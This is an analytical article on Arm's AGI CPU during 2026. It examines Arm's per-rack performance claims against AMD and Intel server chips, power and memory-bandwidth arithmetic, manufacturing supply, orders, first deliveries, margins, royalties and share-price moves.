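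Arm will report chip sales separately once they reach 10% of its revenue, which Child expects in FYE28. Investors can then compare growth in chip sales with growth in royalties, though they will still need Arm to disclose how much of the royalty income comes from data centers.

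## March to October 2026: how the chip compares with Intel's and AMD's

Arm's main performance claim is that a rack of AGI CPUs does about twice the work of a rack of x86 processors. In March, this was an estimate. In October, Arm published results against one AMD processor, with an average of 1.99 times the performance per rack. Most of that lead comes from fitting more servers into the same power limit, and a smaller part from faster chips.

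### The March estimate

At the launch, Awad claimed in *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* that the chip delivers "more than 2x the performance per rack compared to the latest x86 systems". He compared a full 36-kilowatt rack of Arm's servers with a rack of comparable x86 servers. In the fine print, Arm called the figures internal estimates using "industry-standard workloads", but named neither the workloads nor the x86 processor.

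SiliconANGLE reported the claim as a comparison with Intel's chips. The Next Platform also assumed an Intel chip, Granite Rapids, because the x86 core in one of Awad's charts could run two threads, but AMD's cores can do that too. Intel's Xeon 6980P and AMD's EPYC 9755 both have 128 cores and a TDP of 500 watts, so either would fit the x86 rack Arm described, which has 17 servers of 256 cores each.

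In Awad's chart, an Arm core did about 1.3 times as much work as an x86 core. Arm's rack also had 1.9 times as many cores, and multiplying the two gives about 2.4. This fits the claim of "more than 2x", but nobody outside Arm could check the 1.3 without knowing which programs it came from.

By June, Arm was claiming "up to 2x higher performance per rack". Two had been the minimum in March and was now the maximum.

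### The October tests

In October, Arm published a method for testing CPUs on the work that agents create. It developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, according to Uko's *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (2026). The analysis firm Signal65 wrote the report comparing Arm's chip with AMD's. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026) reports that Signal65 confirmed the results but did not test any hardware itself, so the measurements presumably came from Arm.

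Some coverage called this an independent analysis, but only the review was independent. A reviewer can find errors in the calculations or in the settings that Arm recorded, but would have to run the AMD server to find out whether someone else could get more speed from it. Arm's partners aren't neutral either. Meta helped develop the chip, OpenAI is a customer, and Fujitsu designs its own Arm-based processors. Signal65's president, Ryan Shrout, says he spent years leading data center marketing at Intel, a competitor of Arm.

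The method has two parts. The first measures single components, such as a web server, a database or the container in which an agent runs code. The second runs whole agent tasks from public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solutions architecture in Arm's cloud AI business, said that component tests alone can't show how the components work together.

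Arm used seven workloads for the comparison with the EPYC 9755. HardverFokusz.hu gives the results for four of them.

| Workload | What it does | AGI CPU compared with EPYC 9755, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Sorts text into categories | 97% faster |
| SWE-bench | Fixes software bugs | 13% faster |
| Milvus | Finds similar items in a database | 5% slower |
| MySQL | Runs an ordinary database | 12% slower |
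| Average of all seven | | 20% faster |

The average lead depends heavily on fastText. Across the other six workloads, the lead averages 7% to 10%, depending on whether Arm used an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Meta's researchers created fastText, so it is probably relevant to Meta's own servers. A company that mainly runs databases would learn more from the Milvus and MySQL results, where AMD's chip was faster.

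陶 (2026), in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*, reports that the lead was about 20% both per chip and per core. The two figures can't both be exact, because Arm's chip has 136 cores and AMD's has 128. A 20% lead per chip would mean a lead of about 13% per core, much smaller than the 30% in Awad's March chart, though the x86 chip and the programs may have differed.

陶 also gives the results per rack. Arm's rack did 1.7 times as much work as AMD's when agents called tools, 2.2 times as much in the planning category, which includes vector databases and caches, and twice as much on whole agent tasks. Milvus, a vector database, ran slower on Arm's chip, so another workload in the planning category, possibly fastText, must have raised the average.

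Arm also measured how quickly a processor can create a sandbox, or container, for an agent. It tested new sandboxes, prepared ones, and several sharing a core. The delay was up to 45% shorter on the AGI CPU than on AMD's EPYC 9965. This could matter because starting the container and the agent program took 31–48% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' bug-fixing runs. If all of that time shrank by 45%, a run would take 14–22% less time. The real gain would probably be smaller, since 45% is the best case and much of the start-up time went into preparing files.

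Malhotra didn't present the method as an industry standard. *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手* (彦秋, 2026) reports that he said a new agent benchmark appeared almost every week or two, and that customers should look at the components that resemble their own work instead of relying on a single score. That advice applies equally to Arm's own figure of 1.99.

### Where the factor of two comes from

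Arm's rack comparison uses a power limit of 24 kilowatts. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 21 to 23 Arm servers fit within that limit, compared with 13 AMD servers that use 1,700 watts each. With 22 servers, Arm's rack has about 1.7 times as many as AMD's. Combined with the 20% lead per chip, that would make Arm's rack about twice as fast. If the chips were equally fast, Arm's rack would still be about 1.7 times as fast.

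The processors' power ratings give almost the same ratio. XPU.pub notes that five 300-watt Arm chips fit into the power budget of three 500-watt EPYCs. The twofold claim is therefore about performance per watt.

The 1,700 watts are plausible for a server with two 500-watt processors, which leaves 700 watts for memory, storage, networking, fans and power-supply losses. Arm's two-processor blade uses 1,100 watts, according to Agrawal, including 500 for everything except the processors. The AMD server needs 200 watts more for these parts. Some difference is reasonable, because hotter chips need stronger fans and supplying more power causes greater losses. HardverFokusz.hu doesn't mention whether Arm measured the 1,700 watts or calculated them from the parts' ratings.

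The number of AMD servers is harder to explain. Thirteen of them use 22.1 kilowatts, and a fourteenth would bring the total to 23.8, still within the limit. Arm may have reserved some power for a network switch, but its own rack would need the same reserve. At 1,100 watts each, 21 Arm servers use 23.1 kilowatts, and 23 would fit only if each used no more than 1,043 watts.

The table shows how much these choices matter. Every row assumes the same 20% lead per chip and two processors per server.

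| Power limit | AMD servers | Arm servers | Arm's lead per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 kW | 13 | 23 | 2.12 times |
| 24 kW | 13 | 21 | 1.94 times |
| 24 kW | 14 | 23 | 1.97 times |
| 24 kW | 14 | 21 | 1.80 times |
| 36 kW | 21 | 30 | 1.71 times |

The last row uses the 36-kilowatt rack from Arm's launch, which holds 30 Arm blades. In March, Arm put 17 x86 servers in the comparison rack, which allowed each up to 2,118 watts. At 1,700 watts each, 21 would fit. Arm's lead is substantial in every row, but the rack-level lead is closer to 1.8 times than 2 times if both racks use as much of their power as they can.

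An operator that is short of power can also run AMD's chips below 500 watts. Lowering a processor's power limit usually cuts its speed by a smaller percentage than its power use, so AMD's rack would then hold more servers and do more work in total. Arm's chip could be run at lower power too, but it would benefit less because it already runs at moderate speeds.

An operator that replaces AMD's chips with Arm's needs half as many racks and about half the power for the same work, but it saves less money than it may seem. It still needs 83% as many processors, because each one is only 20% faster, and probably nearly as much memory. The benefit is greatest for a company like Meta or OpenAI that can't get enough electricity, and much smaller for one with power to spare.

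The comparison also favors Arm because it uses AMD's EPYC 9755, which went on sale in October 2024, more than two years before Arm expects its first commercial deliveries. SoftwareSeni notes that AMD already sells a denser chip, the EPYC 9965, which fits 192 smaller cores into the same 500 watts. If a server with two of them also uses 1,700 watts, a rack of 13 would have 4,992 cores, compared with 5,712 to 6,256 in a rack of 21 to 23 Arm servers. Arm's rack would then have only 14–25% more cores, rather than the 72–88% more it has against the 9755. The 9965's cores are slower, so Arm's rack would probably still perform better, but by less than a factor of two.

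### Memory bandwidth

Arm attributes the chip's performance to its cores getting more data from memory. Awad wrote in March that x86 processors slow down under sustained load because their cores compete for bandwidth. If he is right, x86 buyers are paying for cores that spend part of their time waiting for data.

The table compares the processors. The bandwidth figures follow from the number of memory channels and the fastest memory that each chip supports.

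| Processor | Cores | Threads | TDP | Watts per core | Peak memory bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 136 | 300 W | 2.2 | 6.2 GB/s |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 128 | 256 | 500 W | 3.9 | 4.8 GB/s |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 384 | 500 W | 2.6 | 3.2 GB/s |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 256 | 500 W | 3.9 | 6.6 GB/s |
| Intel Sierra Forest | 144 | 144 | 330 W | 2.3 | 2.8 GB/s |

Arm's chip has clearly more memory bandwidth per core than AMD's. Intel's 6980P has slightly more than Arm's when it uses MRDIMMs, a faster and more expensive type of memory module. In its product brief, Arm calls its 6 gigabytes per second per core "class-leading", which is true only if the Intel chip uses ordinary modules.

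The EPYC 9755 has 4.8 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per core, which also meets Awad's standard of four to six. It falls short only when each core runs two threads, which leaves 2.4 gigabytes per second per thread.

The October results give the argument only limited support. Arm's chip was 5% slower on Milvus, though it should have done well because searching a vector database reads a lot of data from memory. One possible reason is that AMD's 9755 has 512 MB of shared cache (XPU.pub mistakenly gives this figure per core), four times as much as the AGI CPU, so its cores may read from memory less often. Clock speed could also matter, because AMD's cores can reach 4.1 GHz, while Arm's 136-core version reaches at most 3.5 GHz.

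### AMD's replies and its Zen 6 processors

AMD accepts that the rack is the right unit of comparison. "Customers do not deploy benchmark headlines", it wrote in June in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026). For a modeled 100-kilowatt rack, AMD estimated that the EPYC 9965 would deliver 2.37 times the performance of a competing system. That system was probably based on Nvidia's Vera, so the number doesn't contradict Arm's.

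The two companies also measure different things. AMD's workloads include the databases, web servers and business software around agents, where many threads help, while Arm's include whole agent tasks. 郑 writes in *GPU被CPU拖慢？* that Intel has run its own tests on Xeon 6, focusing on how many agent tasks the chip can handle at once. Each company can truthfully report a lead in its own tests, but a buyer can't combine the results to find out which chip is best.

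The AGI CPU will reach most customers in 2027, when its main AMD rival will be the EPYC 9006, known as Venice. According to AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026), Venice has up to 256 Zen 6 cores and 512 threads, and TSMC makes it on a 2nm process, a generation ahead of Arm's 3nm. It also has PCIe 6.0, so Arm will lose its advantage in connection speed.

Venice will remove Arm's lead in memory bandwidth too. Its 16 memory channels support MRDIMMs at 12.8 billion transfers per second, for a peak of 1,638 gigabytes per second. That is 6.4 for each of its 256 cores, slightly more than the AGI CPU's 6.2. But each Venice core runs two threads, so each thread gets only half of that.

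Whether Arm keeps its lead per rack depends on how much power Venice uses. At Arm's 2.2 watts per core, a 256-core chip would use about 565 watts. If Venice uses less than that, it will use less power per core than the AGI CPU, whose cores, unlike Venice's, can't run a second thread. If Venice uses much more, Arm can still fit more cores into the same power budget.

Digital Terminal's *AMD EPYC Outpaces Rivals in New Agentic AI Infrastructure Benchmark* reports that AMD expects its estimated advantage to rise to 3.30 times with Venice. If this uses the same baseline as the 2.37, a rack of Venice chips would do about 1.4 times as much work as a rack of 9965s. The 9965 should already do more work per rack than the 9755 that Arm tested, so an improvement of that size would remove most, and possibly all, of Arm's twofold lead. However, AMD's number is a company estimate, as Arm's was in March.

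Arm's lead in cores per rack will also shrink. AMD says a liquid-cooled rack of its current chips holds more than 27,000 cores, compared with 45,696 in Supermicro's largest AGI CPU rack. In October, AMD announced Helion, a rack with Zen 6 processors that holds up to 32,000 cores, according to the news outlet Wallstreetcn. Arm's rack would still have 1.4 times as many cores, but Helion could run up to 64,000 threads. The comparison leaves out power, and Supermicro's rack can draw up to 200 kilowatts.

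Arm will have to answer Zen 6 with the AGI CPU 2. It plans only samples of that chip for 2027, so the first AGI CPU will have to compete with Venice for at least several months and perhaps much longer.

### Intel's many-core Xeons

Intel sells two kinds of server CPU. Granite Rapids, which includes the 6980P, has large, fast cores with two threads each, while Sierra Forest has smaller cores with one thread each. The Next Platform strongly suspected that Arm's cores were much faster than Sierra Forest's, which run at 2.2 GHz.

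Burke named Sierra Forest's successor, Clearwater Forest, as one of the AGI CPU's main competitors. Clearwater Forest has up to 288 small cores, more than twice as many as Arm's chip, but only 12 memory channels. With DDR5-8000 memory, each of the 288 cores gets about 2.7 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, less than half as much as an AGI CPU core. This supports Awad's answer to a journalist's question about these chips.

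Low bandwidth and slower cores are a problem for only some kinds of agents. Malhotra says that agents that write software need fast cores because compiling and testing take a long time, and he recommends running only one or two of them per core. Personal assistants and customer service agents, he says, perform many short operations, and the number of agents matters more than the speed of each one. He told journalists that the AGI CPU's efficiency would be most useful for this second group, but a processor with 288 small cores is also best suited to these tasks. Arm's comparison with the EPYC 9755 leaves out the 288-core processor as well.

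Intel disagrees with Arm about limiting each core to one thread. Its next Xeon with large cores, Diamond Rapids, will have the same limit as the AGI CPU, but Intel plans to bring back the second thread in the following generation, Coral Rapids. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in July 2025 that dropping it had put Intel at a competitive disadvantage. Intel has sold server chips of both kinds, so its reversal is good evidence that many customers benefit from the second thread.

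### What it costs to leave x86

A buyer who already uses x86 can install a new AMD or Intel server and run the same programs on it the same day. Switching to Arm requires preparation, even if the chip is better. AMD makes this argument too, listing software compatibility alongside power and cooling among the limits customers face.

Translating the code is usually the easy part, as it was for Meta, and programs in languages such as Python or Java often run on Arm without changes. It takes a company longer to rebuild the packages its programs depend on, fix tests that pass only on x86, and build and check two versions of each release for as long as it uses both kinds of server.

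Most of this cost is the same however many servers a company has, while the savings grow with the number of servers. If Arm's chip does halve the power needed for a given amount of work, a company with a single 24-kilowatt rack would save 12 kilowatts, or about $8,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would pay for very little engineering. A company with a thousand such racks would save $8.4 million a year, enough to pay for a whole team, which helps explain why the largest operators moved first.

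Moving software to Arm can take a long time, even for a company that controls its own software. In November 2025, Arm reported that Google had moved more than 30,000 applications, including Gmail and YouTube, and intended to move most of its more than 100,000. Those already moved were less than a third of the total, though they probably included many of the largest. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have done similar work.

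Companies that rent Arm servers from these clouds have also paid much of the cost of moving to Arm. If they buy their own servers, they can choose between Arm's chip and AMD's mostly on price, speed and power. A bank or manufacturer that has never used Arm would have to pay for the move first, and the October benchmarks don't include that cost.

### Arm's share of the server market

Going by Arm's figures, the largest buyers seem to have largely switched to Arm already. 凤凰网 reported that Arm, in its November 2026 results, put its share of servers at the top hyperscalers at 15% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025, and expected more than 60% by the end of 2026. These figures include Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own chips as well as Nvidia's systems.

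Arm-based chips have a far smaller share of the whole server CPU market. According to 彦秋, the research firm TrendForce estimated in October 2026 that x86 chips had almost 90% of that market in 2025 and that Arm-based chips had just passed 10%. Arm leads only in some parts of the market, such as servers with accelerators.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Child's figures in March implied that hyperscalers with their own CPU designs made up about 48% of the potential market by value. If Arm had half of their servers, those alone would have given it about 24% of the whole market, more than twice TrendForce's figure. Both estimates could be right only if the top hyperscalers bought no more than about a fifth of all server CPUs.

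That is possible if TrendForce counts processors, because ordinary businesses buy many small, cheap ones, while a hyperscaler's chip may have more than a hundred cores. In November 2025, Arm described its own figure as a share of the CPUs that hyperscalers deploy, but by May 2026 it was calling it a share of "CPU compute", which gives more weight to large processors. Arm is also probably counting only new servers, because operators keep servers for about five years, and a share of all servers in use could not jump from 15% to over 50% in one year.

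None of these gains came from the AGI CPU, which Arm had not begun delivering commercially by November. Arm's forecast of more than 60% relies on its licensees' chips. Arm expects to sell $2 billion worth of AGI CPUs across FYE27 and FYE28. If all those sales came in a single year, they would make up about 4% of the whole market, based on Arm's March estimate of roughly $50 billion.

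## May to December 2026: manufacturing, orders and first deliveries

Since May 2026, customers have wanted more AGI CPUs than Arm could promise to make. Demand for the fiscal years ending in 2027 and 2028 passed $2 billion, while Arm had supply to meet about $1 billion of that. By November, Arm was more confident of selling up to $2 billion worth, but its first commercial deliveries were still two to five months away.

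### From the wafer to the server

TSMC makes the AGI CPU's chiplets on silicon wafers. Each processor needs two chiplets, so $1 billion of processors at about $2,000 each would require about a million working chiplets. Even if the chiplets were as large as a foundry can print, about 65 would fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Arm would need about 15,000 wafers, plus extra to make up for faulty chiplets.

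A packaging company mounts the two chiplets on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the chiplets' tiny contacts to the much larger ones on the server's main board. Test machines check the silicon before packaging and the whole processor afterwards. The tests also show how many of a processor's cores work, and that number determines which of the three versions Arm can sell it as.

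Each server also needs memory, which is installed on modules separate from the processor. With 768 gigabytes per processor, as in Arm's reference server, 500,000 processors would need 384 petabytes. According to StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Arm's May results call, Haas said the supply in place for the first $1 billion included memory as well as wafers, packaging and test equipment. He didn't explain whether Arm buys the memory itself or only helps its server partners get it.

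Arm's description of its supply changed a lot between March and July. In March, when an analyst asked about wafers, Hayes replied that Arm had its supply "locked up very well" and that its small quantities were "very easy" for suppliers to provide. Haas was already more cautious in Arm's investor session, where he predicted a supply crunch in memory and electricity and said the company had allowed for one in its forecasts. By July he was describing "a very, very, very tight world". Small orders are an advantage when a supplier has spare capacity, but they give a new customer little leverage when the supplier can sell everything it makes.

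On the July call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Arm couldn't find supply for just another $1 billion in a $50 billion market, when several foundries could make the chip. Haas answered that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million of extra supply. He didn't address the point about foundries, but switching would be slow because the AGI CPU's physical design is specific to TSMC's 3nm process, and Arm would have to redo much of it to meet another foundry's rules.

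Timm Schulze-Melander of Rothschild & Co Redburn worried about a "golden screw", one small missing part that holds up an otherwise complete order. Haas said Arm had no such concern, because it knew its partners' capabilities well and there was no single point of failure. That is hard to accept literally, because TSMC is the only foundry Arm has named for the chip, and a processor can't be finished if even one part is missing. He may have meant only that Arm had reserved enough of everything for the first $1 billion.

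Child cited estimates that wafer supply would grow by 70% to 100%, and memory supply by even more, mostly in 2028 and 2029. He expected supply to stay tight in FYE28, the year Arm plans to sell most of its first-generation chips.

### Why Arm leaves the servers to others

In the last step, ASRock Rack, Lenovo, Quanta and Supermicro build the processors into servers and racks. Wccftech's *Arm doubles AGI CPU revenue forecast to 2 billion by 2028* reported that customers could order these systems from all four companies by May. Haas considered finished racks one of the more attractive ways to buy the chip. Many customers already had software running on Arm, so they could install a rack in a data center and start using it quickly.

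Arm has not fully explained why it doesn't sell racks itself, but the economics are fairly clear. An air-cooled rack holds 60 processors, worth about $120,000 to Arm at $2,000 each. To sell the complete rack, Arm would also have to buy the memory, storage, network cards and power supplies, resell them at a low margin, and carry the loss if prices fell. It would also need a much larger support organisation. Arm has only just started to compete with its licensees, and selling racks would put it in competition with the four companies that now bring its chip to market as well.

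Support is divided the same way. Haas said in May that the server makers build the racks, customers look after their own applications, and Arm is responsible for the firmware and other low-level code that starts the machine. Arm also deals with hardware problems. A customer whose server crashes may therefore first have to find out whether the processor, the board or its own program is at fault to know whom to call.

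Server makers can start from the board and rack designs that Meta is publishing through the Open Compute Project, which is easier than designing their own from scratch. According to Arm, the security company Axiado is working with Arm's engineers to fit Axiado's control cards to the AGI CPU platform. These cards manage and protect a server. They follow an Open Compute Project standard, so a server maker that uses the standard can put the same kind of card in many different machines.

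### Demand, orders and revenue

Arm's announcements about the chip mix demand, purchase orders and revenue, which are easy to confuse. Demand is what customers say they want to buy. A purchase order commits a customer to buy, and Arm earns revenue only when it delivers. The table lists the three separately. All amounts are totals for FYE27 and FYE28 combined.

| | Demand | Secured supply | Purchase orders | Revenue Arm expected |
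|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Over $1 billion | $1 billion | None disclosed | About $1 billion |
| May | Over $2 billion | $1 billion | None disclosed | $1 billion |
| July | Over $2 billion | $1 billion, with progress on more | None disclosed | $1 billion, with more confidence of exceeding it |
| November | Still growing, no new figure | Expanding, no new figure | From several customers, into 2027 | Up to $2 billion |

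Demand doubled within six weeks of the launch. Haas attributed the increase both to launch customers that raised their forecasts and to companies Arm hadn't named in March. Arm reported in May that one of these companies was Verda, a European cloud company that plans to use the chip to coordinate agents. Arm told investors that it was "sold out", but it kept its revenue outlook at $1 billion because it had no supply to meet the additional demand. Wccftech's headline wrongly said that the revenue forecast had doubled.

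In July, Haas said Arm had secured manufacturing capacity for the first $1 billion, but he had already said in May that this supply was in place by the end of March. The new development was progress on the second billion, for which Haas said Arm had become more confident about wafers, substrates, test capacity and memory, though he gave no new amount.

Child said Arm was also "optimizing our customer mix and commercial terms", which probably means giving scarce chips to the customers that offer the best price or the most valuable long-term business. That could take revenue well past $1 billion without a matching increase in the number of chips. 羅 reports that in November Arm similarly attributed its greater confidence to the supply and customer mix it had added in the previous 90 days.

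Arm gave no total for the purchase orders it disclosed in November, and "up to $2 billion" gives only a maximum, so revenue of $1.2 billion would be consistent with it. Some reports also described the earlier demand as orders. 东方财富网 wrote in *Arm业绩指引双双超预期 AI算力需求拉动授权收入翻倍* (2026) that Arm had previously disclosed about $1 billion of orders, but Arm had claimed only demand.

The distinction matters most in a shortage, when a buyer worried about getting enough processors has a reason to ask several suppliers for the same capacity and to ask each for more than it needs. Meta also buys CPUs from AMD and Nvidia. If the shortage eases in 2028, some of the demand above $2 billion could disappear without anyone cancelling an order.

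Arm has also announced that the AGI CPU is coming to Oracle's cloud. In March, Oracle had only voiced support for the chip. Through the cloud service, companies could rent the processor by the hour, which would suit customers too small for Arm to supply directly. Oracle, rather than Arm, would support those customers.

### Whether the first deliveries are late

At the launch, Awad told investors to expect "production by the end of this year". In November, 凤凰网 reported that Arm expected its first commercial deliveries in the fourth quarter of FYE27, which runs from January to March 2027. This may be a delay of up to three months.

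The later date probably isn't a delay, because production and delivery are different milestones. Wafers that TSMC starts in December still have to go through packaging and testing before Arm can ship a processor. Arm had also given the later date well before November. In May, Child said he still expected the first revenue from production chips in the fourth quarter of the fiscal year. The StatementDog transcript is garbled where he divides up the $1 billion, but the amounts seem to be about $90 million in that quarter and $910 million in FYE28. He said this was roughly what Arm had laid out in March.

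In July, Child said Arm would start shipping "at the end of this year". He more likely meant the fiscal year than the calendar year, because Arm used "Q4 of this year" for the January quarter in an answer about margins on the same call. If he meant the calendar year, the November timetable is slightly later, though 东方财富网 described the deliveries in November as still on schedule.

Haas said in July that Arm had already delivered "initial product" to several customers. Since Child described shipping as still to come, these were probably early units for testing and preparing servers. They show that some working processors exist, but not that Arm can make them in volume.

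Shipments have to rise quickly after the first quarter. At $2,000 each, $90 million in sales that quarter is 45,000 processors, or 15,000 a month. Sales of $910 million in FYE28 would take about 38,000 a month. To reach $2 billion over the two years, Arm would have to ship around 80,000 a month throughout FYE28, more than five times its starting rate, unless it raised its prices. Starting a few weeks late would matter much less than increasing shipments too slowly.

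### A lower margin on the first chip

Child's long-term plan assumes a gross margin of at least 50% on chips, but the first generation will earn less. In July, Arm forecast a chip margin "in the high-30% range, maybe low-40s" for the January quarter and for FYE28, and said it would take a couple of years to reach 50%.

The gap comes from work that Arm paid an ASIC company to do. Arm said it would bring some of this work in-house. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for a particular customer or purpose, and an ASIC company prepares a customer's design for manufacture. It may lay out the circuits, arrange packaging and testing, and buy the wafers from the foundry, and it adds its own profit to the bill. So Arm had more help in turning its subsystem into a finished processor than it suggested in its launch presentations.

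Arm didn't name the company. Broadcom reportedly has a contract for Arm and SoftBank's AI chip, but that project is separate from the AGI CPU.

The gap gives a rough idea of what the help costs. A $2,000 processor costs Arm $1,200 at a 40% margin and would cost it $1,000 at 50%. To reach 50% if nothing else changed, Arm would have to save about $200 per chip by doing the work itself.

Not all of that would be extra profit. Arm's payments to the partner for each chip count as a cost of sales, which lowers its gross margin. The salaries of Arm's own engineers count as research and development, which gross margin leaves out. If Arm hires people to replace the partner, its gross margin will rise even if its total costs barely change. Arm saves money only if it can do the work for less than it pays now. That becomes more likely as volumes grow, because a design team costs the same for 100,000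 chips as for a million.

The higher margin will probably arrive with the second or third AGI CPU, since the partner has already done most of its design work on the first. The margin could change before then because Arm's suppliers have raised their prices, and in July Arm was still deciding how much of the increase to pass on to customers. Arm promised a fuller update on revenue and margin with its results for the December quarter.

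Even at a 40% margin, Arm makes more gross profit from selling a chip than from licensing it. On the $1,000 chip in Child's example, it would make $400, four times the royalty on a subsystem. Child also expects the chip business to make an operating profit in FYE28. He said in May that it had added only dozens of people, because the most expensive part of the processor to develop is essentially the subsystem, which Arm designs for its licensees anyway. Sales of $910 million at a 40% margin would give $364 million of gross profit, far more than a team of that size costs. But the chip business would look less profitable if it had to pay its share of the subsystem's development, as a licensee does, instead of leaving that expense with the licensing business.

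Besides hiring experts, Arm acquired DreamBig Semiconductor in July for $265 million to strengthen its networking technology, according to Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). The price was about 40% of Arm's free cash flow in the June quarter. The acquisition probably won't close the margin gap by itself, because it came too late to affect the design of the first AGI CPU and networking is a different skill from preparing a processor for manufacture.

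It could matter more for what Arm sells later. The AGI CPU relies on separate network cards, but with its own networking technology Arm could build some of their functions into a future processor or offer a networking chip beside it. That might cause more trouble with licensees. Arm said in May that its designs had close to 100% of the market for DPUs and SmartNICs, the processors that handle network traffic in data centers, so any networking chip it sold would compete with companies that already pay it royalties.

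### Licences, royalties and the weak phone market

None of the three sets of results depended on AGI CPU sales. Arm's revenue still came from licences and royalties, which moved in different directions.

| Quarter to | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1,490 million | $1,289 million | $1,443 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Licence and other revenue | $819 million | $574 million | $773 million |
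| Growth from a year earlier | 29% | 23% | 50% |
| Royalties | $671 million | $715 million | $670 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 11% | 22% | 8% |
| Growth in annualised contract value | 22% | 13% | 12% |

Much of the 50% growth in licence revenue reflects timing. 凤凰网 reports that Arm attributed it partly to the timing and size of several large agreements and to contracts signed earlier. Annualised contract value, which smooths out such effects, rose by only 12%, and its growth has slowed since March. The 12% rate is still slightly more than Arm needs for its long-term licence target, but it doesn't suggest a sudden jump in demand for licences in the summer.

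Arm collected $670 million in royalties, short of the $721 million that, according to 羅, analysts had expected. Child had forecast growth in the low teens for the quarter. Hsiao (2026), in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, drew attention to royalties lagging behind licensing, since royalties are the recurring part of Arm's income.

Phones were the main cause. Memory had become so expensive that phone makers raised their prices and sold fewer phones. At first this mostly hurt cheap models, on which Arm earns little. By July, Child saw the effect in mid-range and some more expensive phones too. Haas still expected Arm's phone royalties to grow by a double-digit percentage, despite a double-digit decline in the phone market, because newer designs carry higher royalty rates.

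The September figures make that hard to believe, at least for that quarter. Total royalties rose by about $50 million from a year earlier, while data center royalties doubled. Data centers had probably brought in more than $50 million a year earlier, so royalties from everything else probably fell. Since royalties from cars and robots grew by 50%, those from phones and other consumer devices would have fallen by even more.

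Arm will find it difficult to make up the difference this fiscal year. In July, Child lowered his guess for royalty growth in FYE27 from about 20% to the high teens. Royalties grew by roughly 15% in the first half, so they would have to grow by about 21% in the second half to reach 18% for the year.

The memory shortage thus reduces Arm's royalties from phones and limits the number of servers that can use the AGI CPU. The lost royalties cost Arm more for now, because nearly all of a royalty is profit. Royalties were $51 million below the analysts' forecast, and to make up for that, Arm would have to sell about $128 million of AGI CPUs at a 40% margin, which is more than it expects to sell in the first quarter of deliveries.

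Arm's net income fell by 45% to $130 million in the September quarter, while adjusted net income, which leaves out share awards and some other items, rose by 36% to $566 million. The chip business is unlikely to explain the fall, because operating income rose by 23% even after chip development costs. The fall must have come from items outside operations, such as taxes or changes in the value of investments.

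Arm forecast revenue of about $1.54 billion for the December quarter. The $90 million of chip sales planned for the following quarter would be about 6% of that. Even if chip sales go to plan, Arm's results will depend mainly on licences and royalties until well into FYE28.

### The stock after each set of results

Arm's shares fell after all three reports, although revenue grew by at least 20% each time. In May, Nayar linked the drop to Haas's warning about supply. According to ServerNews' *Arm объявила о растущем спросе на её процессор для ЦОД* (2026), investors in July were more concerned about phone royalties, even though Arm reported more demand for the AGI CPU on the same day.

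Arm's shares fell 5.3% to $191.80 at the close on 4 November, along with chip stocks in general. Arm published its September figures that evening. Its results and forecast were both slightly better than analysts had expected, but the shares fell almost 4% in after-hours trading before recovering to a loss of 1.74%, 东方财富网 reported. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 8% in Tokyo the next morning.

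Goldman Sachs kept its "sell" rating and $160 price target after the November results. It thought the royalty shortfall offset the strong licence revenue and the shares would stay within a range. According to 羅, the bank expected investors to focus next on the supply of AGI CPUs, signs of a recovery in phones, and the outlook for FYE27 royalties.

Futurum's *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026), published in August, was more optimistic about the business. It argued that data center spending would drive Arm's growth more than phone sales would, but it identified similar limits on the chip, mainly supply and execution. That was a reasonable reading of the July results, but the November royalties showed that phones could still hold back the whole company, as Simpson of Morgan Stanley had warned in April.

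By early December the shares had fallen further. They lost 6% in one session to close at $166.85, according to EconoTimes' *Arm Holdings Shares Slide 6.01% as Close Falls Below Short-Term Averages* (2026). 第一财经's *Arm Holdings盘前跌超8%* (2026) reported a price of about $165 before the market opened on 4 December. At $166.85, the shares were 13% below their close on the day of the November results and 30% below their April high of $237.68. They were still about 24% above their price just before investors reacted to the launch, and 6% above their close on the day of that reaction.
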